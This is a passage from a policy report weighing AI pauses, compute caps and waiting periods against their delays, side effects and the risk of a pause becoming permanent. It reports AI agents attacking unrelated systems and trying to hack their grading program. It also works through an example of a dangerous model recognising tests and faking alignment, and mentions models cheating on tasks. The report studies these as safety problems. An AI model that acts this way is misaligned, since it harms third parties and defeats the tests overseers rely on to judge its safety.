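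If the delay comes to two or three days, Anthropic makes up about 94% of the lost time. Lifland thinks the simulation slightly underestimates the delay, but even with a delay of a week, the company would make up about 83%. A 14-day waiting period lasts a third as long but has a much larger effect, because it delays the research itself and applies again to every new model.

The postponement could still be worthwhile, since its stated purpose was to prepare better security and alignment before training began. But Amodei's description of six weeks as very substantial is more accurate for the company's position in the race than for the date of superintelligence.

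### If self-improvement is slower than the forecasters think

Ron Bodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, adapted the AI Futures model to allow for parts of research that AI may find hard to learn. He separates two kinds of judgement that researchers need. One is predicting which small experiments will still work at full scale, which AI can practise because a larger experiment soon shows whether the prediction was right. The other is judging whether a better test score will make a model more useful in the world, which is much harder to check.

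In the original model, AI's research judgement improves by three standard deviations for every year of progress at the 2025 pace. Bodkin keeps that rate for predicting what works at scale, but reduces it to half a standard deviation for judging what is useful. AI that can do nearly all white-collar work then arrives in February 2029. With both rates at three, the date is June 2027, close to the AI Futures Project's median of July 2027.

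Changing this one assumption moves the date by 20 months, more than any rule in the table. We should therefore be more confident about which rules cause the longest delays than about the dates themselves. In Bodkin's slower scenario, a waiting period would probably cause less delay, because a newer model helps less when it can't do the hard part of research. Society would also have an extra year and a half to prepare, even without new laws.

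Todd (*"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, 2026) argues that AI is improving rapidly at almost everything, though it is perhaps a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to check. But he lists research judgement among the few skills that may be improving more slowly than average. A weaker version of Bodkin's assumption could therefore still hold, which would put the date somewhere between the two.

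In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026), the futurist Ramez Naam estimates that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. Each advance makes the next one harder to find, so a company might need better AI just to maintain its present pace. As of September 2026, Naam saw no runaway acceleration.

METR's report came out six weeks later and weakens that part of his case. The rest could still hold, because AI could double the speed of research once and then run into diminishing returns. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Cotra includes diminishing returns in her own calculation and still thinks the acceleration could compound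 very quickly. Naam says he could be wrong and that better data are needed.

If Naam is right, waiting 90 days before using a new model for AI self-improvement would do little good but also little harm. The wait slows AI by weakening the self-improvement loop, which he thinks has little effect. It is therefore hard to argue both that self-improvement is too weak to worry about and that the wait would be ruinous.

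A limit on computing power would still matter if Naam is right. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that software progress cannot keep accelerating on its own, because finding better algorithms requires computing power for experiments. It measures AI capability by the length of the tasks that AI can complete, based on how long they take people. In this model, halving the growth rate of computing power halves the growth rate of task length, so AI falls further behind where it would otherwise have been for as long as the limit lasts.

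### What builds up during a pause

A pause on training larger models may not stop companies from buying chips or researchers from improving algorithms. When the pause ends, developers can use the accumulated chips and algorithms, and capability may jump. This accumulated potential, called an overhang, reduces the net delay and may make the period after the pause more dangerous.

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* compares two possibilities. In one, progress resumes at its old rate, so a one-year pause causes a one-year delay. In the other, capability soon catches up with the level it would have reached without the pause. AI Impacts thinks the truth is somewhere in between, but does not know where. In the simulation of Anthropic's training run, capability recovers almost fully, but that pause is short and leaves almost all other research untouched.

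Bodkin's model, like the AI Futures Project's, assumes computing power grows by about 180% a year. After a one-year pause on large training runs, a company whose stock of chips had kept growing at that rate would have 2.8 times as many. It would also have any better algorithms its researchers had found on a smaller scale. The company could then skip some of the intermediate models it would otherwise have built, and lose the chance to learn from failures while the systems were still fairly weak.

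How large the overhang becomes depends on the rule:

- A ban on large training runs lets chips and algorithms accumulate.
- A compute cap slows the search for better algorithms, but leaves the company with chips that it can move back into research. Going from 15% to 64% of its computing power would more than quadruple research computing overnight.
- A waiting period holds back only the newest models, so ending a 90-day wait gives researchers at most 90 days of improvements at once.

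Investment may shrink or enlarge the overhang. If a pause reduced the companies' income, they might buy fewer chips. A compute cap could have the opposite effect, because it leaves more computing power for paying customers, and the companies could spend the extra revenue on chips. After a one-year delay under a cap, progress might therefore be faster than it would have been without the cap.

*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* warns that a pause that ends before the most dangerous period may not add time during that period, and may even reduce it. It proposes a cap that rises gradually, at a rate the authorities can change, to avoid the sudden surge in progress that could follow a pause. This would preserve more of the delay than a short, complete stop, but somebody would have to keep adjusting the cap for years under heavy pressure from the companies.

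The overhang argument is strongest against short pauses that restrict only one input, and it does not show that every pause is useless. If a company recovers 80% of the time lost to a one-year pause, the remaining delay is more than ten weeks. Safety researchers who work through the whole year may gain more than that delay alone would give them, unless the jump in capabilities afterwards makes their results obsolete.

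### Loopholes, late starts and rivals

The simulated delays assume that companies obey the rules. A company could secretly do forbidden research on unmonitored chips. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that this threatens waiting periods as well as caps. Under the proposed remedy, companies would report how they use their chips and outside auditors would check the reports. Dean and Larsen (2026), in the fuller version of the compute cap proposal, suggest a report every two weeks and think that strong auditing could keep the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat.

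SB 27, a bill introduced in California on 8 December 2026, shows how drafting can remove much of a rule's effect. From April 2027, it would impose a compute cap and a waiting period on companies that spend over $1 billion a year on frontier research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, support the bill and think it might, "quite optimistically", gain a year or so. But the bill doesn't specify the size of the cap or the length of the wait, and independent checks on how companies use their chips would begin only in October 2028.

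The bill also exempts models trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations. Algorithms are improving so quickly that a new model below this threshold can probably outperform a larger one that is several months old. A company could use the small new model for research and avoid most of the waiting period. Kaplan's observation about algorithms suggests that any rule that defines dangerous models by the computing power used to train them has the same weakness.

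The date a rule takes effect may matter even more. One member of the AI Futures Project has a median forecast of May 2027 for the full automation of AI research, and his colleagues' medians fall later that year. If full automation is one month away when the rule takes effect, halving the speed of research delays it by only one month. On Bodkin's timetable, the same rule would have almost two years to work before AI could do most white-collar jobs.

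Slowing American companies delays superintelligence only if nobody else builds it first. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Chinese developers kept their present pace, a two-year slowdown in the United States alone would delay the first superintelligence by a year at most. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks the United States has more room to slow down than this suggests, because it has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, and that advantage becomes more valuable as AI takes over research. This advantage would help the United States recover a lost lead, but only by speeding up development again, which would undo the delay. A longer worldwide delay would require China to slow down too.

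## Evidence on how much risk the extra time removes

The rules now under discussion in the United States would delay AI by a few days to a year. The delay is worthwhile only if launch risk falls during that time. Binder's and Bostrom's models assume a rate of safety progress, which most of the examples so far have set at 10%, but nobody has measured it. Some experts think an extra year or two of safety work would help a great deal, while others think the work will take decades.

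### A year or two, well spent

In September 2026 Amodei argued that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent the time on alignment. He thinks a pause in 2023, when an open letter called for one, would have made little sense because researchers would have had little to study. That year's models could not act coherently on their own or deceive anyone in a significant way. He compares work on their alignment to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology.

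Amodei writes that current models are an "almost endless gold mine" of insight, partly because they now fail in ways worth studying. In an incident involving the companies OpenAI and Hugging Face, for example, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet.

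Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, lists the four areas in which he would use the time:

- operational excellence, which means monitoring AI agents, confining them securely and removing faults from training environments and data
- alignment, or training models to behave well
- interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model
- testing, which gets harder as models get better at appearing aligned

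Operational work resembles ordinary engineering, and a year of it could plausibly remove a large share of the known faults. Nobody can promise the same for alignment or interpretability, because researchers don't yet know which methods will work on a superintelligence. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) criticizes Amodei for asserting without argument that good choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems and that carelessness could make things much worse, but he doubts whether care is enough for far more capable systems.

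Amodei's argument about 2023 could also be used to dismiss a pause today. If the models of 2023 were too primitive to teach us much about those of 2026, the models of 2026 may be too primitive to teach us much about superintelligence. By this reasoning, there would always be a better time to pause until it was too late. Bostrom's model also tends to favor putting off a pause, because in it, safety progress is fastest after the finished system exists.

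Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) give the case for stopping early in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Nobody can reliably predict when an AI system will become dangerous. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control its use as well as further training. Meanwhile, more chips spread around the world and become harder to track. An early pause may teach researchers less, but governments can enforce it more easily.

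### Many years, or no set date

Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project want the risk to be very small before anyone builds superintelligence, and they think this will take many years. They doubt that another year or two, even with AI doing much of the research, would be enough for researchers to know with high confidence how to align a superintelligence. America's lead over China is much shorter than the time they think is needed, so they conclude that an international agreement is probably required.

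This disagreement is partly about the target. The table uses the same formula as the earlier timing models to show what a steady rate of safety progress would achieve.

| Yearly fall in launch risk | Risk after 2 years, starting from 20% | Years to reach 1%, starting from 20% | Years to reach 1%, starting from 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18% | 58 | 89 |
| 10% | 16% | 28 | 43 |
| 30% | 10% | 8 | 13 |
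| 50% | 5% | 4 | 7 |

If launch risk falls by 30% a year, two years of work cut it from 20% to about 10%. Amodei could fairly call that a great reduction. Lifland could reply that 10% is still far too high, and that reaching 1% would take about six more years. They could agree about the rate and still recommend very different delays. But some of their disagreement is about facts. In November, Amodei wrote that the right choices can make the risks "very small", and he mostly discussed what American companies and lawmakers should do.

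Yudkowsky and Soares start from a much higher estimate of the risk. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast et al., 2025), which they helped write for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), predicts human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's. It argues that such a system would very likely pursue its own goals, and that these would very likely be the wrong ones.

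Scher and colleagues, who also work at MIRI, give several reasons for this pessimism. Developers create an AI through automated training instead of writing its goals into it. They mostly can't read the resulting system's inner workings, so they can't check how it would act in a new situation. They have also failed at easier problems, such as stopping users from tricking models into giving forbidden answers, or stopping models from cheating on tasks. The hardest problems may appear only when a system is so capable that people could not recover from a failure.

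None of this shows that the problem would take decades to solve, and Scher and colleagues don't say that it would. They accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially. They would plan a longer one because nobody knows how hard the problem is, and because a long agreement can still end early. Their conditions for lifting the restrictions include years of successful alignment research and a consensus that its methods work.

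If safety progress comes in jumps, it makes more sense to end a pause when a condition is met than on a set date. Suppose launch risk stays near 95% until somebody makes a fundamental discovery, then drops to 5%. A pause would remove almost none of the risk if it ended a year before the discovery, but nearly all of it if it ended the day after. A steady yearly rate of risk reduction, like those in the table, would describe this case badly.

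AI may also change how much safety research can be done in a year. If AI systems can do alignment research, a short pause might be enough. Scher and colleagues think relying on this would be an irresponsible gamble, because systems weak enough to trust may not be able to solve alignment quickly, and stronger ones may be misaligned themselves. If the gamble works, though, a one-year pause late in development could allow more safety research than all the years before it.

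### Why the rate is hard to measure

Observations of today's models can't settle the dispute. Amodei writes that incidents similar to the one involving Hugging Face, but less severe, have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Researchers can learn what to fix from these incidents, but they can't work out a rate of safety progress by counting them, because the count also depends on how capable the models are, how many people use them and how closely anyone monitors them. If the count doubled next year, the models might have become less safe, or the monitoring might have improved.

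Developers can also test models under controlled conditions, but a model that is good at appearing aligned may pass a test that it ought to fail. Suppose, as an invented example, that there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous. A dangerous model fails a certain test 60% of the time, and a safe one fails 3% of the time. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 9%. Now suppose that a dangerous model recognises the test 95% of the time and then behaves as well as a safe one. A pass then lowers the chance of danger only from 20% to 19.5%, so the test is almost useless. This is the worst case, since a model that suspects a test may not change its behaviour, but developers can't easily tell whether it has.

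In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Häggström compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon. A driver who can't see the edge has to stop, because slowing to 50 km/h doesn't help. Pacing works better if tests can detect a danger before AI development reaches it. Amodei wants to use the extra time to try to clear the fog, a possibility the metaphor leaves out.

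Interpretability could make tests harder to fool, because researchers would examine a model's internal activity as well as its behaviour. In Ball's account of Amodei's essay, it could work almost like a brain scan for an AI. Scher and colleagues were less hopeful in 2025, writing that researchers could sometimes find features inside a model that were associated with particular inputs or outputs, but that its deeper workings remained opaque. A pause would give researchers time to build better tools, but nobody can say how many years that would take.

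There is a more basic reason why none of this evidence gives a yearly rate of risk reduction. Launch risk is the chance that a future superintelligence causes a catastrophe, while incidents and tests reveal particular behaviours of much weaker systems. Developers can also train away the behaviour that a test measures without removing its cause. Any progress they have made so far came while AI development was running at full speed. The value of a delay depends on how much safer the extra time makes a launch, and estimating that would require a comparison with a slower world that nobody has observed.

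### What restraint adds to research and testing

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, says in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) that safe development depends on three abilities: developing each new level of AI capability safely (safety progress), telling how dangerous the next step would be (risk evaluation), and slowing down, stopping or changing course when safety requires it (capability restraint).

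Carlsmith argues for restraint on the grounds that safety research takes time, and that developers who don't have enough time before each step will eventually take a step that destroys humanity. He says this holds even if AI systems do most of the research, because they need time too. Opponents can deny that developers could realistically run short of time, but Carlsmith argues that if they accept the possibility, their plan for that situation is to die.

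That conclusion supports having the ability to stop, which is a weaker claim than saying we should stop now. Carlsmith calls this "building the brakes", and it is the part of his case he is most confident about. The value of brakes depends heavily on how well governments can evaluate risk. In the report's earlier example, launch risk is 20% and a five-year constraint cuts it by a quarter, which gives a score of 1.036. Suppose the 20% is an average of two equally likely possibilities, a risk of 2% and a risk of 38%. If tests could tell which one was true, governments could impose the constraint only in the dangerous case and avoid its drawbacks in the other, raising the score to 1.048. If tests couldn't tell them apart, governments would have to impose the constraint in both cases or in neither.

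Carlsmith grants that even successful restraint delays both the benefits of superintelligence and the protection it might provide. He is also fairly pessimistic about achieving restraint in practice, particularly between countries. Governments can track large collections of chips but can't easily detect work on algorithms. As algorithms improve, people can do more with any chips the restrictions miss, which may limit how long restraint can last.

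He also distinguishes between "red-lighting", which stops further progress, and "green-lighting", which approves the next step once it is safe enough. Red-lighting is easier to design. Green-lighting would require some international body to judge the safety of particular systems, which might be hard unless countries shared their algorithms and other secrets with rivals. But a regime that can only stop progress has to hold for as long as the danger lasts. If it starts to fail after a few years, it will become urgent to decide who may proceed, and nobody will have worked out how.

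### How a pause can raise the risk

Extra time also helps only if the same people, or more careful ones, are leading AI development when it ends. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. He gives no probabilities but calls them "many and quite plausible", and several would directly increase launch risk.

The most obvious way a pause could fail to reduce risk is that the work moves elsewhere. If a law stops careful companies, less scrupulous developers or less cooperative states may carry on, perhaps in secret. Suppose a careful company could launch now at a risk of 20%, but instead pauses for five years and cuts its own risk to 15%. In the meantime, a careless rival with a launch risk of 30% may finish first. If there is a one in three chance of that, the average risk is 20%, the same as without the pause. If the chance is 47%, the average risk is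 22%, and it would have been safer for the careful company to launch at the start.

A national security exemption could have a similar effect inside a single country. Bostrom thinks it would push AI work from civilian companies into the military, where it would be less open and more focused on destruction. Alignment work might also be less competent there, and a small group could find it easier to seize power. Governments often exempt their armed forces from rules they impose on everyone else, so this is among the more likely risks on his list. An agreement that also covered military projects and included inspections would avoid much of the problem.

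Enforcing a slowdown creates its own danger. Bostrom fears that a control apparatus strong enough to find the chips, inspect the buildings and watch the researchers could push the world towards totalitarianism. Carlsmith's main worry is similar. He thinks many forms of international restraint would concentrate power and centralise AI development, especially if they also let some projects go ahead.

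Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse. Without an agreement, they say, a private company would probably build superintelligence, and one to ten people might control it. They would limit the enforcers' authority to a narrow set of activities and divide it among several countries. This reply should carry weight with anyone who expects superintelligence to obey its makers. It is a less natural argument for MIRI to make, because MIRI expects that nobody would control a superintelligence. On that view, the choice is between some risk of tyranny with an agreement and a large risk of extinction without one.

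Other items on Bostrom's list concern politics. If governments pause too early, people may decide the pause was pointless and refuse another one later, when it would help more. If campaigners warn of disaster and none comes, fewer people will listen to them next time. A badly written law might burden safety teams with paperwork, and an aggressive campaign could provoke AI companies into uniting against it and sidelining the researchers who worry about risk. Bostrom allows that a failed campaign could do some good, for example by winning more money for safety research as a compromise.

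A pause also gives criminals and armies more time to use existing AI while defenders lack the help that a better system might give them. The yearly background risk in the test could therefore be higher during a pause than it is today. Two other dangers, covered elsewhere in this report, are that capability jumps suddenly when the pause ends and that the pause never ends.

### Who stops

How likely these harms are depends on who is doing the pausing. Bostrom compares three cases.

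| Who pauses | What ends the pause | Main dangers |
|---|---|---|
| The leading company, by giving up its lead | A competitor catches up | Too little time to help |
| One government, by imposing a moratorium | A political decision | Bureaucracy, military projects, work moving abroad |
| Many governments, by agreeing on a prohibition | A joint decision | Secret projects, concentrated power, no way to restart |

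Bostrom finds a pause by the leading company relatively attractive, because it needs no new agency and ends by itself. But the company's lead limits how long the pause can last, and CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic's lead to be less than one month when it matters. If launch risk starts at 20% and falls by 30% a year, a month removes about 0.6 percentage points. If it falls by 70% a year, the rate Bostrom assumes for the first months after the system is finished, a month removes about 1.9 points. Either reduction would easily be worth a month's delay, but the remaining risk would still be more than 18%.

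Companies could gain more by pausing together. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a fallback in *Against SURA* (2026) in case a global pause is impossible. The companies that take alignment seriously would stop together just short of superintelligence, use up their joint lead on alignment research with the help of very advanced AI, and release the result just before less careful rivals could overtake them. Alexander prefers a global pause, but he objects to demanding that careful companies stop on their own whatever everyone else does, because this would give up the fallback and, he thinks, gain little.

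Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, answers in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that building a lead to use it for safety is in practice the same as racing, because each careful company has to speed up now to have any time later, which shortens the time available to everyone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, accepts that a global pause may well fail, and that the fallback would then matter a great deal. But he expects that reasonable versions of stopping would on balance help the fallback too, although he is unsure.

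In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposes something between the two. One company would stop its capability research, define the pause in terms that suit its own teams, and move its staff to alignment and products. If other companies didn't follow, it would resume. In the example with a careless rival, this would keep the chance of being overtaken low, though the company would lose a short period of capability research if nobody joined. Irving admits that the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals were really responding, and that companies are not used to acting on such evidence.

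### Two international plans

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but did nothing to stop other countries, the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years. A pause that gives safety work more time than that would have to involve the whole world.

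The AI Futures Project proposes Plan A in *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario in which the American and Chinese governments act together and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. *AI 2040* presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the two countries would agree to a slowdown that each could verify, while companies in several countries kept developing AI slowly and safely. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* calls the joint system of regulation the linchpin of the plan. The economy still roughly doubles every year in the scenario, so people alive today would lose much less than they would in a decade without any new AI.

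Plan S, the agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues, would stop progress towards superintelligence altogether. It would forbid training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²². Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, an advanced AI chip, would have to keep the hardware in a monitored facility. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

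The plan would also ban some research, a step it presents as undesirable but necessary. It cites an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, one chip could do the work of 16 after about two and a half years, and inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers. The limit on training would weaken just as quickly. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times as many operations to train as the plan would allow. By the spring of 2026, developers could have built an equally capable model within the limit. The proposal says it would have been technically sufficient in 2025 but that delay could undermine it.

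In Carlsmith's terms, Plan S relies on red lights, while Plan A needs green lights from the beginning. Plan A keeps producing new models for researchers to study, which fits Amodei's view that safety research needs capable systems to work on. But it also depends on somebody being able to judge when the next system is safe, and current tests are weak evidence for that. Plan S depends less on tests and more on enforcers, who have to keep it in force for decades without knowing when the work will be finished.

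Both plans could fail if someone cheats. Scher and colleagues think inspections, interviews with researchers and protection for whistleblowers would reveal most secret projects, and that sanctions or stronger measures could stop them. They admit that chips would still exist, so a country that broke the agreement openly might need little time to build something dangerous. Destroying the chips and the factories could extend that time to a decade or more, but would cost much more and be harder to agree on. Leaders might have to choose between tolerating a suspected secret project and ending the agreement to race against it.

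Amodei rejects a pause partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build superintelligence first. This objection is strong against an American pause but weaker against an agreement that also binds China. He also calls a pause infeasible, and neither plan currently has the political support it would need. Lifland proposes pausing American research immediately, as a signal to China, and negotiating. If China refused, American companies would resume, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead.

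### Five points, none, or two lost

The report's test shows how much depends on these side effects. The table keeps the other values from the original example, with an 80% chance of a good outcome and a background risk of 0.1% a year. The five-year constraints have a 2% chance of becoming permanent, and the one-year constraint has none. The second column shows how high the chance of being overtaken by the careless rival would have to be to produce each change in safety over five years.

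| Change in the chance of a good outcome | Chance that the rival launches first | Five years | Five years, counting ordinary deaths | One year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +5 points | 0% | 1.036 | 0.995 | 1.061 |
| None | 33% | 0.975 | 0.937 | 0.999 |
| −2 points | 47% | 0.951 | 0.913 | 0.974 |

A one-year constraint that adds nothing to safety falls just short of breaking even. A five-year constraint has to add about two points to break even, mostly to offset the chance that it becomes permanent. When the careless rival is included, the five-year constraint breaks even only if the chance of being overtaken is below about 20%. A government that considers all three rows equally likely should expect a gain of one point, which is too little for a five-year constraint to break even (it scores 0.987). That government should look for a better-designed constraint or a shorter one.

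If nobody overtakes the careful developer, even slow progress in safety can justify a delay. Cutting a 20% launch risk by two percentage points in five years requires safety work to remove only about 2% of the remaining risk each year. Plan A's ten-year delay, with the same 2% chance of becoming permanent, would need about 1.3% a year. Amodei, Lifland and even someone much gloomier about alignment research could all expect more than that. On the impersonal view, their disagreement about the speed of safety research therefore affects how long to wait much more than whether to wait. Someone who also counts the ordinary deaths that superintelligence could prevent would need a rate of about 6% a year to justify waiting, and at that level the missing measurement of how fast safety work reduces risk could decide whether to wait.

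## Past technology restraints and the chance that a pause becomes permanent

In the report's running example, a five-year constraint has a 2% chance of becoming permanent. That is only a round figure, and if the chance were above about 5%, the constraint would not be worthwhile. Two online essays from November 2026 disagree about how large the chance is. The pseudonymous wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, predicts that if we try to pause AI now, nobody will ever build superintelligence, and considers that worse than a moderate existential risk. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks the risk of not starting again for an extremely long time is low, and finds the opposite view so strange that she wonders whether she is missing something.

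### How a temporary pause could last

A pause could become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. Bostrom describes a moratorium that politicians present as brief and then keep extending.

One of his explanations is that people seem to discount the immediate future much more steeply than the distant future, which psychologists call hyperbolic discounting. For example, someone resolves to go for a swim and then balks at the cold water. A constant discount rate could explain this only if it were about 50% a minute, which would be absurd in any other context. People can therefore sincerely plan to launch superintelligence on a certain date and still think "not today" when the date arrives.

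In a hypothetical example, officials give anything that happens t years from now a weight of 1/(1 + t). The danger of a launch comes on launch day, while the benefits are 1.5 times as large but start a year later. Five years ahead, the danger counts for 1/6, or 0.17, and the benefits for 1.5/7, or 0.21, so the officials approve the launch date. When that day arrives, the danger counts for 1 and the benefits for only 0.75, so they postpone the launch by five years. They approve the new date, then postpone again when it arrives.

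Officials who discount consistently might also keep waiting if they are always fairly young and healthy. Each group would prefer to wait, and before its members grew old, a new group that also preferred to wait would replace them. Bostrom doesn't calculate how long this could last, but his basic timing model allows a rough estimate. Suppose the people in charge always have a yearly death rate of 0.5%, roughly that of Americans in their early fifties, and launch risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year. If they care only about their own life expectancy, they launch after about 16 years, when the risk is just under 4%. If launch risk falls by only 1% a year, they launch immediately, because waiting gains them too little. Only people who are already as healthy as a successful launch would make them, such as those in their early twenties, would always prefer to wait, and people that young rarely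 run governments. Replacing each generation of officials with a younger one can therefore lengthen a pause considerably, but probably can't make it endless.

The conditions for ending a pause could be a bigger problem. If a law requires companies to prove that a system is safe, the pause may continue by default, because one of the main fears about advanced AI is that it will hide its intentions even under close examination. MIRI's Plan S requires a consensus that alignment methods work, rather than proof, but a few determined sceptics could withhold that consensus for a long time.

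A stigma could also keep a pause in place. Bostrom thinks a moratorium is more likely to last too long if it comes from a political movement that makes the idea of superintelligence shameful than if officials introduce it for practical reasons. After such a movement, a politician who wanted to lift the ban would have to defend superintelligence itself, not just argue that the safety work was finished.

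The institutions that enforce a pause could also make it harder to end. *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, an online essay, argues that a global government strong enough to enforce a moratorium would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny. Even a well-behaved agency would have staff and a budget to protect, so it might resist ending the pause. Bostrom worries most about global agreements because, if every country enforced the ban, no country could show the others what they were missing by continuing to develop AI.

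Of the obstacles to resuming AI development, wolajacy worries most about funding. wolajacy argues that AI progress depends on steady improvement in computer chips (Moore's law) and rapid growth in investment. Investment depends on momentum, debt and market sentiment, and would be hard to restart once it stopped. A pause would therefore probably cause an "AI winter", a period when funding and interest dry up, leaving only Moore's law to drive progress.

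But an AI winter would delay AI development for a long time, not end it permanently. The AI Futures Project's model assumes that computing power for AI grows by about 180% a year. If growth came only from chips that doubled in performance every two years, the growth that now takes five years would take about fifteen. AI research went through winters in the 1970s and around 1990, and investors returned both times. The account also leaves out better algorithms, which Kaplan ranks above computing power as a source of recent progress.

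The prediction of a winter also conflicts with the fear of an overhang, because a pause might cause a collapse in investment or a dangerous surge but is unlikely to cause both at full strength. A compute cap would be less likely than a complete stop to cause a winter, since companies could keep selling services and buying chips.

### Why it might end anyway

Grace compares people who fear a permanent pause to someone on fire who refuses water because they might never get warm again. If superintelligence is as valuable as its supporters believe, future people are unlikely to forget about it. She thinks those who worry about permanence assume that present society is much more capable of acting than future societies will be, and would give up a lot to keep the decision for themselves.

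This is a good answer to the fear that people will keep putting off the launch. It is weaker against the fear of tyranny, because people who remember what they want may still lack the power to get it. It also assumes that people will notice what they are missing, but nobody can campaign for a cure that only a superintelligence would have discovered, the way patients can for a medicine that a government has taken away.

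Grace also argues that the stakes of too much regulation are tiny compared with those of too little, because a bad rule usually slows AI down by accident. This argument depends on her claim about permanence, since an endless ban would be much worse than an accidental slowdown. Her comparison with a fire also fits high estimates of the danger better than low ones. Someone who thinks superintelligence has an 80% chance of killing everyone would obviously make reducing that danger the first priority, but someone who puts the chance at 2% wouldn't see it as an emergency like a fire.

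Competition may be the strongest force against a permanent pause. Bostrom thinks rivalry would probably prevent endless delay, except where a single actor dominates or an international body has broad discretion over timing. Carlsmith worries about almost the opposite, that better algorithms will make restraint fail too soon, especially if countries don't trust one another. Bostrom also mentions an extreme case in which a pause lasts until consumer hardware can run a superintelligence, at which point nobody can enforce it.

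A ban on chips could last indefinitely only if it also stopped research on algorithms everywhere, as Plan S tries to do. The features that would make a ban effective for twenty years could also keep it in place for two hundred years.

Governments and companies can make a pause less likely to become permanent by deciding in advance how it will end. Bostrom suggests that the United States and China could suspend large training runs for a fixed period, while inspectors check that their biggest AI centres are idle. Irving proposes that a company that pauses should resume training if its rivals don't pause too. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano says he wants companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise, he argues, China could steal a superintelligence that was still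 in development, and American companies could no longer slow down even if they saw their models going wrong. An outside team could test whether a company's security was good enough, which is much easier than testing whether a superintelligence is safe.

Even the people who want the longest bans don't want them to be permanent. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that it would be a great tragedy if humanity never created minds smarter than its own. They reject the choice between building such minds now and never building them, and want people to take the time to do it properly. The founders of such a ban would therefore intend it to end, but their successors might not.

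### Five past restraints

People have restrained powerful technologies before, and some of those restraints lasted much longer than others.

| Restraint | Began | Ended | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some recombinant DNA experiments | July 1974 | February 1975 | 7 months |
| US funding for some gain-of-function research | October 2014 | December 2017 | 3 years |
| EU halt on approving genetically modified crops | October 1998 | May 2004 | 5½ years |
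| Gap in US permits to build nuclear reactors | 1978 | 2012 | 34 years |
| Human reproductive cloning | 1997 | Still in force | 29 years so far |

In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked researchers around the world to put off two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining genetic material from different organisms. One kind would give bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and the other would put genes from animal viruses into bacteria. Researchers generally observed the voluntary moratorium, which ended in February 1975 at a conference at Asilomar in California. About 150 people attended, most of them scientists, and they agreed to resume work with stricter safety precautions for experiments with higher estimated risk, while still ruling out the most dangerous ones.

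The scientists who paused recombinant DNA research in 1974 wanted to do the research themselves, and they soon met to decide how to continue. Nobody seems to have measured what was lost during the seven-month pause, and the rules that followed may have mattered more. Harvard scientists trying to make human insulin in bacteria had to take their experiments to a high-security laboratory in England, while the company Genentech avoided the restrictions by building the gene from chemicals. Genentech succeeded in 1978, and American regulators approved the insulin in 1982. The US government relaxed the rules as evidence accumulated that most of the experiments were safe.

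Gain-of-function research can make a virus more dangerous or more contagious, often to learn how it might evolve in nature. In January 2012, influenza researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause on some of this work, but it lasted a year. In October 2014, after accidents at government laboratories, the White House stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or easier to spread between mammals. The pause initially affected 21 projects, and the National Institutes of Health later let 10 of them continue. The pause ended in December 2017, when the government introduced a special review for such experiments. There is no good estimate of what was lost to the pause, partly because nobody knows what the missing experiments would have found.

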